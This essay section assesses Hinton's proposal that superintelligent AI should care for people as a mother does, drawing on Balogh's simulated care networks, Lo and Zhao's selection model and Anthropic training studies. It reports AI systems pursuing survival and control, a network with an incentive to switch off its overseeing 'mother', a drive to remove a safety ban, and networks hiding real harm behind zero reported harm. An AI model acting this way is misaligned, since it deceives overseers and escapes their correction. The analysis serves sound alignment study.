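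## Whether the findings support giving AI systems a parental kind of care

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled modern neural networks, proposed that AI systems more intelligent than people should care for us as a mother cares for her child. An AI system has no genetic relatives, so the nearest natural parallel to his proposal is the care that some animals and people give to unrelated young.

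### Hinton's reasons and his doubt

According to El Cronista, Hinton expects any advanced AI to develop two goals, survival and control. Both are useful for almost any task, so a system could adopt them while pursuing something harmless. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart system would realise that nobody meant that. But Hinton says today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, not our well-being.

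He looked for a case in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one, and the only one he knows is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Entrepreneur reports that he did not know how to build a maternal instinct into AI.

A baby controls much less than this suggests. Its cries can bring its mother, but she decides where it sleeps and what it eats. Hinton seems to accept this, since Ma also reports his view that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people to get things done.

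In an interview that Zhao (2025) describes, Hinton argued that an AI with deep maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not turn theirs off to make life easier. By October 2026 he seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) cites a report by the Spanish news agency EFE that he questioned, at a science festival in Tenerife, whether developers could create a protective drive that would survive in such a system. This account is second-hand, so it is hard to know how strong his doubt was. At the same festival, he told *The Telegraph* that "we're toast" if we don't make AI systems care about us, so he has not given up the idea.

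Hinton earlier made a good argument that an AI that cared about people would have a reason not to deliberately delete that care, because it would foresee that doing so might harm them. But the care could weaken by accident, as a side effect of a change the AI made for some other purpose. Human mothers are also a less reassuring example than Hinton suggests, since mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns.

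### Raising a neural network to care

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to build a version of the idea in a small simulated world. One network starts as the child, and a "mother" network teaches it to look after simulated people. They sometimes ask for water, and someone has to serve each request within two steps. The water may be poisoned. The child network can hand it over, swap it for clean water, or ignore the request and do its own task for a reward.

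"Care" here means a score for each action, based on the least harm to others that the network can guarantee if it takes that action and then chooses well. An action that leads to no harm scores 1, one that leads to a missed request scores 0.2, and one that leads to a poisoning scores 0. The network may choose only actions that score at least 0.5. If there are none, it may choose only the highest-scoring ones. It chooses among these based on its own reward. The scores below are for a request with poisoned water and two steps left.

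| Action | Score for the immediate result | Score that counts later harm | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do a fast version of its own task, which uses up the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Do its own task for one step | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Doing its own task for one step harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to swap the water and serve it.

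During training, the mother blocks harmful proposals and carries out the right action herself. The child learns its scores from her judgements and from what happens to the people, and its own reward never affects those scores. Balogh shows that a simple penalty would not be enough, because a large enough reward can outweigh it, while a ban holds however large the reward is. If helping earns thanks worth 3 and harm carries a penalty of 100, the network will choose harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 103.

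In the main test, the network learned with two people and then, without the mother, entered a world with four. Balogh raised the reward for the network's own task from 2 to 60, and in all five runs harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world. In a further experiment, Balogh trained networks on another task in a way that made their internal representations of harmless and harmful speech more similar. He accepted a learning step only if the network could still make every required judgement with a safety margin. The networks protected by this check caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, although the check rejected 72 of the 120 learning steps proposed in one run. This directly answers the worry about accidental loss, at least in a world small enough to check every case.

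The guarantee has several limits:

- It needs a correct model of the world and a fixed list of 27 kinds of situation and action. When Balogh let two people ask at once, or let the water run out, the old scores permitted some harmful actions.
- The scores must come from a good source. Suppose that a fraction f of what the network learns comes from a voice that always reports that everything is fine. The score for a missed request then drifts from 0.2 towards 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches 0.5 when f = 0.375.
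- The method does not protect the mother. When the network could switch her off during training, it had an incentive to do so if the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task.
- Balogh increased the network's temptation but not its intelligence, and has no general result on whether it would choose to keep the mechanism.

The last limit is the most serious for Hinton's proposal, and the design of Balogh's network may make it worse. Rat mothers want to reach their pups, but the network favors its own task once the reward for it is high enough, and only the ban stops it. A system that could rewrite its own code would have an obvious motive to remove the ban unless it wanted people to do well.

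### When helping people pays an AI lineage

Even if no AI system ever deleted its own care, systems without it might spread faster. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this as natural selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Each individual in their model is a running copy of an AI system, and a lineage is a family of copies that inherit the same policy. Copies multiply by earning resources such as revenue and attention. An *aligned* copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a *self-directed* copy spends everything on replicating itself.

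People can reward copies in return. Suppose that they reward an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one, by mistake, with probability 1 − s. Each reward is worth B, measured as a share of what a self-directed copy normally earns. An aligned copy ends up with 1 − c + sB on average and a self-directed copy with 1 + (1 − s)B. The aligned copy does at least as well when

rB ≥ c, where r = 2s − 1

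This r measures how accurately people target their help, not relatedness. With B = 0.5, c = 0.2 and s = 0.8, r is 0.6 and rB is 0.3, which exceeds c, so alignment is advantageous. If s falls to 0.6, rB falls to 0.1, below c, and alignment is disadvantageous. If people help all AI systems equally, r is zero and alignment is never advantageous, however generous people are.

Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. The two are alike in that both require the benefits of helping to go disproportionately to those that carry the helping trait. But in Hamilton's rule the benefit, B, goes to the recipient, while in the AI model it returns to the helper that provides the care. That makes the condition closer to the one for mothers that take turns nursing (wb > c).

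Alignment can survive without everyday rewards if people give priority to aligned copies when restoring systems after a shared failure. Helping people then works like insurance, and a lineage does best if it puts part of its effort into helping and the rest into replication. The shares of effort below follow from Lo and Zhao's formula if a failure occurs in 2 percent of AI generations and alignment uses 10 percent of a copy's resources.

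| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to what people can restore | Share of aligned behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even perfect targeting sustains only modest alignment here, and a little self-sufficiency eliminates it. Lo and Zhao add that targeting may disappear, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and people who leave it to others still share the benefits. Strict control can also fail. Heavy penalties can favour systems that merely appear aligned if evaluation is imperfect, and imposed alignment can erode once the restrictions end.

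The model describes what could happen under its assumptions, one of which is that self-directed activity harms people. Lo and Zhao do not estimate how likely that outcome is. Developers can choose which systems to copy, so they may be able to keep care advantageous for longer than blind selection would. But they would have to reward the care itself, and competition may push them to reward other things.

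### Whether trained care carries over to new situations

Developers cannot train an advanced AI on every situation it will meet, so its care would have to extend to situations outside its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this kind of transfer in older versions of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the model's score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits.

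This suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct can work better than training it on examples. But Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. The successful methods may be exceptions. Behaving well in an ethics test is also very different from having a lasting concern for people.

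In Balogh's small world, a network that had learned to serve "Anna" and "Béla" by name failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Networks that processed everyone in the same way did not have this problem. The difference resembles that between an animal that bonds with one infant and an animal that becomes more responsive to infants in general. Hinton's proposal needs the general kind of care.

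### The objection that AI parents would weaken people

Some critics do not want AI to be a parent. El Cronista reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's proposal and called for human-centred AI instead. Others doubt that present methods can produce care. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that "computers don't give a damn", and cites Alison Gopnik's work as evidence that current approaches to AI miss the intelligence involved in caregiving. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy parental care into a machine, but it does not show that doing so is impossible.

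Rousse is more concerned about what successful care might do to people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that if machines do more and more of our work, we may forget how to run our own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The writer Brian Christian compares this to a parent who spoils a child. Rousse thinks people could lose the more basic ability to care about things for themselves. For example, someone who lets an AI write their messages and arguments gets less practice at working out what matters to them. Rousse does not measure the size of this effect.

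Defenders of parental care can reply that spoiling is bad parenting. In Gopnik's account, a good carer helps the other person become independent. But Christian also points out that carers often override what someone wants now for that person's own good. With a toddler this is usually fine, because the parent knows more and the child will grow up and make their own decisions. People would probably never catch up with a superintelligence, so its authority over them might never end. Most parental care in nature is temporary, so the animal evidence is a poor guide to what permanent care would do to its recipients.

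Rousse also notes that caring about something is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations. Strong care can go wrong, as when the bonobo Chapman looked after Rouille but did not return her to her mother. An AI strongly attached to people could make similar mistakes if it misjudged what they needed.

### What remains without kinship

An AI system shares no genes with people, so relatedness is zero and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect it to care for us. Hinton's proposal may still work, because adoptive parents show that a carer can love a child without any genetic tie. But their capacity for that love evolved in ancestors who mostly raised their own young, and developers would have to give it to an AI in some other way. Balogh proves a simple version of this point by showing that if nothing in a network's objective or inputs depends on whether others come to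 harm, it will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful.

Without kinship, an AI's care would have to rely on triggers, learned bonds or returned benefits. Nobody has tested any of these in a superintelligent system, so applying the animal findings to one is only an inference.

Other animals can exploit the signals that trigger parental care, as cuckoos do. If an AI cared for anything that showed signs of being a person in need, people or other AI systems could fake those signs. A more suspicious AI would sometimes refuse people who really needed help, just as nesting birds that guard against cuckoos sometimes reject their own eggs.

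An AI might even fake the signs itself. Balogh gave some networks a way to hide what happened to the people they were supposed to serve. A network that learned from reported outcomes hid the real ones at almost every step. Actual harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level, while reported harm stayed at zero. A network that judged by people's actual condition caused no extra harm. Basing an AI's care on people's actual condition would therefore be safer, but only if the AI cannot tamper with the evidence.

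Learned bonds, by contrast, can be too narrow. An AI that bonded as a ewe does with her lamb might serve its own user or company at everyone else's expense. Bonding with a baby does not make people reject other babies, but it does not seem to make them care much more about other babies either.

Care between unrelated Agta households seems to depend on benefits given in return, as it does in Lo and Zhao's model. AI care for people that depends on such returns may last only while people have something to offer. If AI systems become able to maintain and copy themselves, they will need people less, and this reason for care will weaken just as the systems become powerful enough for their care to matter most.

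Unrewarded care can still persist as a by-product of a useful trait, as it does in birds that feed cuckoos. An AI's concern for people might similarly survive if it were hard to separate from abilities that make the system useful, such as noticing what a user needs. But selection can separate care from the useful trait when indiscriminate care reduces an animal's reproductive success enough, as it seems to have done in acorn woodpeckers. If developers could build an equally useful system that had no real concern for people and was cheaper to run, competition would probably favour it.
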